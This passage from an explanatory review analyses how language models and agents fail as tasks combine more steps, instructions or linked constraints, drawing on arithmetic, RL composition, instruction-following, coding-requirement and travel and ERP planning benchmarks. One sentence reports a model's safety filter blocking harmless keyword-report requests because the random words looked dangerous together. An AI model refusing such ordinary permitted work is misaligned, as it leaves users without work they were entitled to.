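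An agent that notices its mistakes can have a much larger c. With a 1% error rate per step, fifty separate calculations are all correct 61% of the time. A chain of fifty steps at that rate ends correctly 82% of the time if the agent has a 4% chance of recovering from an earlier mistake at each step. Depth helps because a later step may expose an earlier mistake, as when a bad edit makes a program crash. When the parts are separate, an agent has to check each one to get the same benefit.

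Wide problems also require more memory. In a simple chain the solver needs only the latest result, but in a wide problem it has to store earlier results and retrieve them later. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with between two and twelve layers all scored below 1% on products of two four-digit numbers after standard training. The researchers found that these models could not keep earlier results available while producing later digits.

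### What changed with reasoning models

Models that reason at length can write down intermediate results and refer back to them, and they soon handled much larger numbers. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reports that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right.

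In May 2025, no model was credited with solving the hardest problem on the same test, a nine-digit multiplication. But the software had rounded the expected answer, which made it wrong, so some models may have lost the point for a correct answer.

The failures of 2023 did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. Dziri and colleagues' formulas still apply, but newer models have a smaller ε.

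Many models still get worse as the numbers grow. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested models from four companies on multiplication problems given as text, images or audio. They defined a problem's load as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a load of 16. Accuracy was often close to zero above a load of 100, which is the load for multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. Load predicted accuracy almost as well as more detailed counts that included carrying.

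Carrying seems to matter among problems of the same size. *Close enough?* (2026) found that small Qwen3.5 models became less accurate as carrying increased, at nearly every problem size with enough data to tell. Carries link the columns of a multiplication, so this is some evidence that dependence adds difficulty beyond the number of digits. But carrying also requires extra additions, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

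Reasoning models can also fail without making more mistakes per step. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about the rank of a matrix, which takes a long but routine calculation to find. Calculation made up about 65% of its reasoning at the easiest level but less than 40% by the seventh, while guesses about the answer took up more. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate on the harder problems. It failed more often partly because it left steps out, which p^n doesn't account for.

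### Two skills in one problem

The compounding formula makes a useful baseline when an experimenter joins two problems. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) did this with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, by replacing a number in one question with the answer to another. It compares the score on the linked pairs with the product of the scores on the separate questions:

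Δ = S_comp − S_1 × S_2

A negative Δ means a model does worse on the pairs than compounding predicts. Cheaper models did about as well as expensive ones on the original questions but fell well behind on the pairs, so similar scores on separate steps don't guarantee similar scores on a chain of two.

Sun and colleagues tried a more demanding kind of combination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematical skills separately, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then tested it on problems that needed both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. These factor into (x^2 + 1)(x^3 − 1) and (x^2 + 1)(x^2 − 4), so the answer is x^2 + 1.

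Training greatly improved some separate skills. Accuracy on problems about rotating polygons, for example, rose nearly 70 points from 13%. Problems that combined skills mostly improved by a few points or not at all, and those with polynomials and common divisors didn't improve. The largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, for pairs of closely related skills. Replacing either skill with a similar one made these gains much smaller.

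However, OMEGA tests more than the ability to combine known skills. Its designers chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other, so the model also has to discover how the skills fit together. Models also hadn't mastered some of the skills. Accuracy on one kind of pattern-matching problem reached only 22% after training, and a model that usually fails at a skill will usually fail at problems that require it.

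Models do better when the parts fit together more simply. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate moving objects. On several combinations it had never practised, such as a moving box with gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems, up from almost none. According to the paper, the results differ from OMEGA's because a programmer can merge two simulation modules without inventing a new line of reasoning.

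### Practice at combining

Several studies suggest that models get better at combining known steps when they practise combining them, and that practising the separate steps isn't enough. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used invented functions that transform strings of letters. Through reinforcement learning, a model that already knew the functions learned to apply one to the output of another. The skill extended to chains of more than two functions and to a different task whose separate steps the model knew. When they rewarded the model only for single functions, it excelled at those but still couldn't combine them.

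*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar effect with mathematics problems. Adding pairs of linked problems to training raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve longer problems only if the model can start from shorter ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if the model had seen two-part examples in an earlier stage of training. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because a model that never solves a long problem never earns a reward, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model could begin with simple combinations.

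*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the arrangement of the steps as well as their number. A single step might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, the model had to carry out several such operations and give the final state. Some tasks repeated one operation in a chain, others mixed insertions with deletions, and others split into branches whose results the model had to merge.

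Practising single steps helped slightly with chains that repeated one operation, and little or not at all with chains that mixed operations. On the branching tasks, a small Qwen3 model did the single steps almost perfectly, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Training on whole tasks worked much better, though accuracy still fell sharply with size. He and colleagues conclude that coordinating separate branches is a bigger obstacle than length or switching between operations. This is not settled, because the branching tasks used a different data structure from the chains.

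They also offer a mathematical explanation in which familiarity plays a central part. The failure rate on a combined task is at most

C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single steps in training, and C measures how poorly the training covers the situations that come up in the combined task. With ideal coverage, C equals the number of steps. Twenty steps with a 1% error rate then fail at most 20% of the time, and compounding predicts 18%. If the combined task leads to situations that were rare in training, C is larger and the guarantee is weaker. If it leads to situations that never occurred, low error on single steps guarantees nothing. Branching tasks do this by offering several possible next steps at once, which never happens in single-step training.

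He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test with tool calls, which are closer to what agents do. A model trained on requests needing one call did poorly on requests needing several. It may have learned to make one call and stop, so a model can fail to combine steps even when the steps don't depend on each other.

### Three operations in different shapes

The number game Countdown allows a cleaner test of arrangement. The player must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Unlike multiplication, Countdown has interacting constraints, because a number used in one part of the expression can't be used in another. The numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 make 24 as 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), and a player who begins with "6 ÷" has to see that the other three numbers can make a quarter.

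In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. Every puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, so the amount of work stays the same while the shape of the expression changes. The table shows how often answers of each shape were correct, for expressions whose last operation is a division.

| Shape | Example | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
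|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C + D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three on the left | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Three on the right | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The balanced shape has a depth of 2 and the others have a depth of 3, so depth made a difference with the number of operations fixed. The two unbalanced shapes have the same depth, but the smallest model did much worse when the complicated part was on the right. The gap was only three points for the largest model. Park and colleagues attribute this gap to writing from left to right, which makes a model commit to the division before it has worked out what to divide by. These percentages exclude puzzles where a model didn't find the right shape, so they aren't success rates for whole puzzles.

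Models' greater familiarity with some patterns could easily have produced a false result. The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one, so models get far more practice with the sum. Park and colleagues avoided this imbalance by choosing the pattern first and then finding numbers to fit it, which made all patterns about equally common.

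When Park and colleagues trained a model on example solutions instead of rewarding its own correct answers, it learned the shapes in a different order and had no special difficulty with right-heavy expressions. The puzzles and their constraints were the same, so the order of difficulty must have depended on the training as well as the shape.

A combination that a model has practised often may therefore be easy for it however many parts interact, and a simple one may be hard if it is new. Generating problems gives researchers some control over how familiar they are to the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems with more than 90 trillion solution templates that lets experimenters set the number of operations. *Scheherazade* (2024) links the same GSM8K problems either in the order a solver needs them or in reverse, which changes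 only their arrangement. Such methods make it unlikely that a model has memorised a particular problem. They don't show how often it has met the same pattern of steps in other material, and outside researchers can't check the training data of most commercial models.

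## Many instructions at once, and coding requirements that depend on each other

People who delegate work to an agent often give it a list of rules, such as which files to leave alone, which tests to run and how to report the result. Each rule is a constraint, and most are easy and familiar on their own. Experimenters can add rules one at a time while keeping the task the same, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the number of constraints from the effect of their interaction.

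### Five hundred keywords in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that has to include a list of exact words. The words come from American companies' annual filings, and the list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of ten. A program searches the report for each word, and "accountable" doesn't count as "accountability". Accuracy is the share of required words that appear, averaged over five runs.

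These constraints hardly interact, since including "revenue" barely limits where "logistics" can go. But the required words all have to fit in the same report. When given 500 of them, OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
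| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models and found three patterns of decline. The best two, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed nearly perfect on lists of up to 150 words or more before their accuracy fell. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Llama 4 Scout lost most of its accuracy early and then levelled off. It included between 23 and 34 of the required words whether the list had 50 words or 500, so it may have written much the same kind of report each time. Most errors on long lists were complete omissions. On lists of around 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss words near the end.

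Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the lists into the thousands. GPT-5.5 kept 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Some failures had little to do with keeping track of the list. Claude Opus 4.7's safety filter blocked some requests because the random words looked dangerous together, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

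A few constraints of other kinds can be much harder to meet than thousands of keywords. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing a short text under 1 to 12 constraints, such as an exact number of sentences or a ban on repeating words. The best model, GPT-5.5, met only 79.8% of the individual constraints, and its chance of meeting all of them fell below half when there were seven.

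### Requiring every instruction to hold

IFScale gives credit for each word, but a lawyer who needs every required clause in a contract can't use one with only 98% of them. The compounding formula p^n gives o3, with 97.8% accuracy on 250 words, a 0.4% chance of writing a complete report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 98.4% on 100 words, about a 20% chance. A model would need to include each word about 99.986% of the time to have an even chance of including all 5,000.

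Errors can also cluster in particular runs, which makes complete success more likely than the formula predicts. Llama 4 Maverick included an average of 27.7% of the 500 words, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over its five runs. One nearly complete report and four with about a tenth of the words would produce those figures.

A longer list of instructions can lower the all-or-nothing score because it gives a model more chances to fail, and because each instruction may become harder to follow alongside the others. To separate these effects, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (*When Instructions Multiply*, 2025) added up to ten compatible instructions to the same writing tasks and up to six style rules to the same programming problems. They then tried to predict how often models would follow the whole list.

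They first predicted how often all the instructions would be followed by multiplying the success rates for instructions given alone. On the writing tasks, these predictions were off by an average of 0.21 with five instructions and 0.34 with ten, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used success rates measured in the presence of the other instructions, the errors fell to 0.04 and 0.02. Failures were therefore close to independent within a list, but each instruction was harder to follow in a longer list.

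That extra difficulty could come from having more instructions to keep track of, or from interactions between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when it had five others. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 99% to 20%. The other rules required a licence notice and a written description of each function, both of which can add long lines of text. Harada and colleagues chose rules that a programmer can satisfy together, but a model that meets one in the usual way may still break another.

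### ANCHOR's graphs of coding requirements

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests coding agents on explicitly linked requirements. An agent gets a real problem from a software project and instructions on how to do the work. For example, it might have to reproduce the bug before fixing it, edit only one directory, run certain tests, and list the commands it used.

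Each separate requirement is a node in a graph. The edges stand for three kinds of relation:

- AND means that the agent must meet both requirements.
- THEN means that it must meet both in the stated order.
- PRIORITY means that the two requirements pull against each other and the agent must uphold the more important one.

A composite is a connected group of requirements, and no requirement belongs to more than one composite. It differs from a constraint graph, where the nodes are things to be decided. Two requirements linked by AND don't have to limit each other.

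The 358 tasks contain 2,836 single requirements, about eight per task. Each composite adds one checklist item for the relations among its members, for a total of 600. Programs check simple things such as which files changed, and a language model judges the rest from the code and the record of the agent's actions.

ANCHOR reports the share of single requirements met, the share of relation items met, and the share of tasks where the agent passed every item. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Cline, had the highest scores, at 70.1%, 63.7% and 19.0%. It solved the underlying coding problem in 43.6% of tasks. The study used two agent frameworks, Cline and OpenCode, which are software that connects a model to its tools.

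Zhu and colleagues measure the size of a task's combined graph by its graph load, which for a single composite is the number of nodes plus the number of edges. As the load rose from 8–16 to 29–46, the all-item pass rate, averaged over seven models, fell from 9.4% to 2.7% in Cline and from 11.2% to 4.2% in OpenCode.

### Why the fall isn't evidence of interaction

Longer checklists could produce this fall without any interaction between items. If every item has the same independent chance of passing, multiplying the number of items by r raises the all-item pass rate to the power r. Since 0.094^1.53 is about 0.027, a checklist 53% longer would explain the whole fall in Cline, and one 45% longer would explain it in OpenCode. Graph load roughly tripled between the two groups of tasks, so checklists could plausibly have grown that much.

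The estimate is rough because failures aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69.0% of all checklist items. If failures were independent, it would get a perfect score on about 3% of tasks with an average-length checklist, but it got a perfect score on 19.0%. Failures evidently cluster in some tasks, so the checklists might have to grow by more than half to explain the fall.

The all-item score also penalises agents for handling some conflicts correctly. Suppose a developer wants a small change but cares more about keeping an old interface working, and the agent can't do both. An agent that writes the larger change passes the PRIORITY relation but fails the size requirement, so it can't pass every item. Even a perfect agent will score lower on larger graphs if they contain more such conflicts.

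Some requirements are also faulty. Five engineers judged 94% of the requirements in 50 tasks feasible. If the other 6% are spread at random, about four in ten tasks contain at least one requirement that the agent can't meet or that prevents it from solving the problem. Larger graphs would again be affected more.

Zhu and colleagues warn that the score gets stricter as items are added, and that they didn't vary graph size, relation type and task difficulty independently.

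The average share of individual requirements met is more informative, because it doesn't automatically fall when a checklist gets longer. In composites of two to five requirements, agents met between 57% and 68% of the individual requirements, with no steady decline as the composites grew. Agents solved the coding problems about as often with the extra requirements as without them, but this doesn't show that the requirements are easy to combine with the work, since an agent can ignore them and still fix the bug.

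The pass rate on relation items does fall as composites gain edges, from 54.3% with one edge to 44.0% with four in Cline, and from 53.3% to 40.1% in OpenCode. But each composite has only one relation item covering all its edges, so this item also becomes stricter as edges are added. If each edge held independently 54.3% of the time, all four would hold only about 9% of the time, far below the 44.0% observed in Cline.

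### Doing things in order

Comparing results by type of relation avoids the problem of checklist length. Agents passed 46.7% of THEN relations, 58.1% of AND relations and 64.0% of PRIORITY relations. THEN has the same requirements as AND, plus the right order, so the 11-point gap between them suggests that order adds difficulty.

The gap may have other causes, because the THEN and AND relations involve different requirements. Many ordering rules concern workflow, and agents met only about 50% of workflow requirements, compared with 67% of limits on what they could change. The judge was also less reliable on THEN and PRIORITY relations than on simpler items. It sometimes accepted actions in the wrong order, but correcting those errors would lower the THEN score and widen the gap.

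The same models satisfied AND relations as often as single requirements, about 58% of the time, which is surprising because an AND relation needs at least two requirements to hold. The requirements joined by AND may be easier than average, or may tend to succeed and fail together. The judge may also have been too generous, because it tended to pass items that the agent had only partly completed.

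PRIORITY relations come closest to interacting constraints. Agents score high on them, but these relations are easier to satisfy by definition because only the more important requirement has to hold, so the high score doesn't show that agents handle conflicts well.

Order also matters when the content stays the same. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026) gave six open models the same rephrased quiz questions, with instructions either to answer them in sequence or to jump between them. Accuracy was lower when the models had to jump. This is better evidence than ANCHOR's for an effect of order, but it isn't evidence about interacting constraints, because answering one question doesn't limit the answers to the others.

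Other benchmarks of linked instructions have scoring problems similar to ANCHOR's. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) introduced ComplexBench, which includes instructions to complete tasks in sequence or to choose between branches. Harada and colleagues point out that these more complex structures also contain more instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that ComplexBench also automatically fails every requirement that depends on a failed one. If a model meets each of three requirements 80% of the time, linking them in a chain lowers its average score to 65%, even though its work is the same.

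ComplexConstraints, a benchmark from Surge AI, has constraints that interact in more realistic ways. In one of its 75 prompts, a restaurant owner needs a weekly schedule that satisfies 18 interlocking conditions on languages, days off, training and religious restrictions. The best models score below 40%. But each prompt has between 15 and 40 grading criteria and no matched version in which the constraints don't interact, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the interactions.

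### Testing instructions in pairs

Comparing pairs of instructions avoids the problem, since the number of instructions is always two. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions and compared each pair's joint success rate with the product of the two individual rates. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than expected from the individual rates. The paper's confidence interval for this share runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, so the true figure may be lower. In one example, a model never wrote exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same answer, although the two instructions are compatible.

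This is direct evidence that interaction can make instructions harder to follow, at least for some pairs. In a longer list, following one instruction can also break several others. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write its answer in JSON, a strict data format. This broke four other instructions, which called for a heading, a short title, a summary line and text entirely in lowercase.

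The number of conflicts also grows faster than the number of instructions. Anand and Chattaraj drew their longer lists at random without removing contradictions, so a list of five contains on average 0.65 pairs of instructions that can't both be followed, while a list of twenty contains about 12. As the lists grew from one instruction to twenty, the share of instructions followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 20% for GPT-5-mini. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because no answer could follow every instruction in a list that contained a contradiction.

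Vasileva concluded instead that the number of constraints matters but interference between them hardly does. She based this on the finding that failing one constraint was almost unrelated to failing another in the same answer, with an average correlation of 0.067. Most exceptions were pairs that depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic that needs a sentence for each letter.

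But constraints can interfere without their failures being correlated. Suppose a model follows each of two instructions 90% of the time when it is given alone and 60% of the time when both are given, and the failures are independent. The failures have zero correlation, even though each instruction makes the other much harder to follow. Anand and Chattaraj's test would detect this, because the model follows both instructions 36% of the time instead of the 81% expected from the rates for each instruction alone. Vasileva also removed combinations that couldn't be satisfied, rejecting about 98% of candidate lists with twelve constraints. The constraints in the remaining lists probably interact less than a random set of requirements would.

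*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calculates a conflict score for a list of instructions by testing every pair and counting the answers that break at least one of the two. Among lists of the same length, those with higher scores had lower compliance, even after the model had revised its answers. The correlation was −0.79 for lists of two and −0.37 for lists of ten. However, two instructions that are each hard alone also get a high score, even if they don't interact. For lists of two, the score measures almost the same thing as the compliance it is used to predict. Subtracting the failures expected from each instruction alone, as Anand and Chattaraj do, would give a better measure of interaction.

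Even that measure depends on the model. The pattern of conflicts and helpful combinations correlated only weakly across the three models that Anand and Chattaraj tested (0.23 to 0.28). Logical contradictions are the same for every model, but most of the other conflicts may depend on how each model usually writes its answers.

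## Trip booking and factory planning with constraints set by the experimenter

Trip booking and factory planning are full of constraints that don't depend on an agent's writing habits. For example, if a hotel has no free room on the night a flight lands, no agent can combine the two. These tasks are also closer to the work people delegate than puzzles or writing exercises are, because the agent has to look up information in a database and each booking or order affects what it can do next. As with generated logic puzzles, the experimenters know which choices each constraint links.

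### TravelPlanner

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 1,225 requests for trips lasting three, five or seven days. The easiest requests set only a budget, the medium ones added a second condition such as a type of cuisine, and the hardest had three conditions. Every plan also had to meet eight commonsense constraints, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice.

Combining trip lengths with numbers of conditions could have separated their effects, but the agents solved too few requests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 0.6% of the test requests when it had to look up the information itself and 4.4% when the experimenters supplied it. With the information supplied, it solved 8.0% of the easiest requests, 2.7% of the medium ones and 2.2% of the hardest. The easiest requests were also for a single traveller, while the others could be for up to eight.

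Xie and colleagues note that agents met many individual constraints but rarely all of them, and conclude that agents fail to consider several constraints together. Independent failures on individual constraints would explain the result just as well. With the information supplied, GPT-4 Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. If failures were independent, multiplying its success rates for the eight constraints would predict about 12%. Independent failures could also explain the results in *PlanningBench* (2026), where GPT-5.4 passed 92% of individual checks but passed every check on only 63% of tasks. Six independent checks per task would be enough to produce that gap.

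TravelPlanner was no longer a hard benchmark within a year of its release. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash write many plans for each request, then combine and revise the better ones using a program's feedback on their errors. Its success rate rose from 5.6% for a single plan to 95.6%, without the formal solver that some other systems use. Up to 800 independent attempts at each request reached only 55.6%, so much of the gain came from revising plans in response to feedback.

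### Ten constraints or five fixed appointments

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 150 city trips to plan around timed-entry slots, opening hours, minimum visit lengths and travel times. For example, entering a museum at 10:30 pushes lunch past noon, which shortens the afternoon. GPT-5.2, the best of ten models, produced a workable itinerary for 32.7% of the trips. People managed 78% on a sample of 30 trips.

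Averaged over the ten models, the success rate was 36.3% on trips with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If models met each constraint independently, with the same chance as on the trips with six or seven, the other two rates would be about 27% and 19%. Each constraint therefore seems harder to meet when there are more of them. Interactions between constraints could cause this, but so could having more stops to schedule, which is probably also true of trips with more constraints.

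*WorldTravel* also measures more directly how tightly linked a trip is, by counting the activities with a fixed start time. On the 30 trips with the most such activities (five each), GPT-5.2 succeeded 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than on the full set. The five models tested on these trips averaged 18.0%, compared with 17.3% on all 150. Thirty trips are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but there's no sign that more fixed appointments make a trip harder. They may even help in one way, by leaving fewer options to consider.

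### How CRAB-Bench builds a trip

Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), in *CRAB-Bench*, control the links between choices more directly. Every trip in their benchmark has an outward flight, a return flight, a hotel and an attraction. Each item has several properties, such as a flight's date, time of day, seat type and price. A valid trip has to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

- General rules apply to every task. For example, business class has no middle seats.
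- Conditions on a single item come from the customer, who might want a morning flight.
- Links between items involve two or more of them at once, such as a total budget, or a hotel room that is free from the day the flight lands.

To guarantee at least one valid trip, the program that generates the tasks builds the answer first. A constraint solver picks values for the linked properties that satisfy all the links, then fills in the other properties of each item. The program then adds about 2,000 decoys to the database.

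Most decoys are unsuitable on their own. For each condition on a single item, the program creates items that break it but meet the others, such as a flight that leaves at midday but is otherwise suitable. The remaining decoys are suitable on their own but can't be combined with other items without breaking a condition. If every suitable flight costs $350 and the customer has $700 to spend, a $400 hotel would put any trip over budget.

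Decoys could accidentally fit each other. Suppose the only valid trip starts on 20 June, and the program adds a hotel room that is free only from 22 June. If it later added a flight on 22 June, the two decoys might form a second valid trip. So after adding each decoy, the program rechecks the remaining candidates and drops any that would now fit.

The benchmark has 200 tasks in four groups of 50, built from one, two, three or four starting solutions. Parts of different solutions can often be combined, so the average number of valid trips rises from 1 in the first group to 53 in the last. Tasks in the first group have an average of 1,819 decoys that fail on their own and 215 that fail only in combination. An agent that first filters out those that fail on their own is left with about a tenth of the decoys. If these are spread evenly over the four items, there are still about nine million combinations,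 of which one is valid.

### A trip from Chicago to Pittsburgh

In one example request, a customer wants to travel from Chicago to Pittsburgh, leaving any day from 20 to 25 June and staying three nights. The flights must be in the morning, the hotel must have at least three stars, and the trip may cost at most $1,200 in total.

In an example with invented prices, the agent picks the cheapest morning flight, which leaves on 21 June and costs $150. The hotel now has to be available from 21 to 24 June, and the return flight has to be on 24 June. The only suitable hotel costs $250 a night and the morning flight back costs $350, so the trip comes to $1,250. Each item meets the customer's conditions, but the total is too high. The agent has to go back and try another departure date, when the flight may cost more but the hotel much less.

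If the customer had to leave on 22 June, the agent would know the hotel dates and the return date before its first search. It could then search for each item separately, as long as the total stayed within the budget. Fixing the date turns several constraints between items into constraints on single items.

### Fixed and flexible dates

Wang and colleagues compared these two kinds of task using four models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Next.

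| | Fixed departure date | Flexible departure date |
|---|---|---|
| Active links between items, on average | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Decoys, on average | 2,066 | 1,999 |
| Pass@1, lowest to highest model | 26.9% to 61.5% | 8.3% to 33.3% |

All four models did much worse with flexible dates, even though the number of decoys was about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that linked subtasks are a major bottleneck for current agents. Of the travel experiments, this one comes closest to varying the links while keeping task size fixed.

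The samples are small, however. The percentages correspond to 24 tasks with flexible dates and 26 with fixed dates (8.3% is 2 of 24, and 61.5% is 16 of 26). The decoy counts match the group of 50 tasks with one valid trip, so the comparison probably leaves out the other 150 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model overall, solved 33.3% of the flexible tasks. If it also had the highest score on the fixed tasks, 61.5%, the gap is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 50. The agreement among the four models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all worked on the same tasks. If the flexible tasks are hard for some other reason, all four scores would be lower.

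Flexible dates can also mean more work, because the agent may have to search several days instead of one, compare more results and ask the customer more questions. Keeping the number of decoys in the database equal doesn't prevent this, because an agent with flexible dates may have to look at more of them. A person would probably take longer too, so the experiment doesn't show that links predict failure better than human completion time does.

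The result also doesn't show that links make one another harder to satisfy. Suppose every failure came from a broken link, and each link held independently with the same probability. A success rate of 61.5% with 2.5 links would then mean that each link held 82% of the time, and 5.5 links would all hold 34% of the time, which is almost exactly DeepSeek's score. However, the calculation overstates the drop that compounding would cause, because many failures had nothing to do with links.

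The number of valid trips, which a count of links can't capture, also mattered. Agents generally booked a correct trip more often in the groups with more valid trips, although the number of decoys hardly changed.

### Payment errors and impatient customers

In CRAB-Bench, another language model plays the customer. It mentions only a few facts at first, gives the rest when asked, and may be curt or impatient. An agent passes only if the final bookings meet every requirement and match what it told the customer.

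Wang and colleagues sorted 356 runs with wrong final bookings by what went wrong. The agent failed to handle the payment in 37% of them, and the customer gave up early in 25%. The agent booked items that broke the requirements in 23%, and completed only part of the trip in 6%. Only the 23% clearly involve constraints, and in some of those runs the agent may have broken only a condition on a single item. But some customers may have given up because the agent couldn't find items that fitted together.

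Other runs failed even though the agent booked a correct trip. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the bookings right in 62% of tasks but passed only 32%. It often booked a hotel or attraction without first naming it to the customer. The comparison of fixed and flexible dates uses the overall pass rate, so it includes these failures. Comparing the bookings alone would better test the links.

With the same trips and constraints, a more cooperative simulated customer raised DeepSeek's pass@1 from 61% to 75% and Qwen3 Coder Next's from 20% to 45%.

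DeepSeek solved only 12% of tasks on all four attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the figure would be 14%. Assuming the 61% and 12% scores cover the same tasks, DeepSeek could book few trips reliably, and chance largely determined which runs failed. By contrast, an agent solves many of METR's software tasks every time. A customer who words things differently in each run probably adds to the randomness.

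In a newer benchmark, the hardest constraints are ones the customer never mentions. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable trips. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a flawless plan for 46.2% of them, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. Some requests describe the type of traveller, such as a family with children or a disabled person, and leave the agent to work out which facilities they need. GPT-5.6 met these unstated needs 46.3% of the time, but met each of the other eight requirements at least 86.7% of the time.

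One of those eight is whether the traveller can get from each place to the next in time on the same day, which links several choices. The strongest agent failed it on 13.3% of tasks and the weakest on 93.8%. Weaker agents may have serious difficulty with linked choices, while the strongest agent's failures come mostly from not noticing what the traveller needs.

### Planning purchases and production

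*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduced ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent plans a company's purchases and production. (*Anchor* is unrelated to ANCHOR, the coding benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.) The agent works in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) program that companies use to record their orders, stock, purchases and production.

Rana and Ivanov consulted ten people who work with ERP software and wrote each type of task as a set of constraints and a goal, usually to spend as little as possible. A solver finds the best plan, and a program uses the same constraints to write the agent's instructions and the tests that grade its work. The tests accept any plan that meets the constraints and does as well as the solver's.

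In one of the easy tasks, four customers have ordered a total of 32 sound panels, due in six to eight days. The company has 27 in stock, so it needs five more. It sells the panels for $442.85 each and wants a profit margin of at least 28.7% on any that it buys in. There are four offers:

| Offer | Arrives after | Minimum order | Price per panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 days | 11 | $278.72 | On time, 37% margin |
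| Express | 3 days | 3 | $380.63 | On time, but only 14% margin |
| Freight | 12 days | 9 | $253.30 | Too late |
| Bulk | 18 days | 18 | $143.53 | Too late |

Only the Priority offer works on its own, so the company has to buy at least 11 panels to get the five it needs. The solver's plan uses the 11 panels for the two customers who ordered four and seven, and serves the other two from stock. The deadlines, the margin and the minimum order are simple rules, but the agent has to consider them together to choose a supplier and a quantity. Harder tasks add production in several stages, machines with limited capacity, and parts that several stages compete for.

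### Bigger tasks with more constraints

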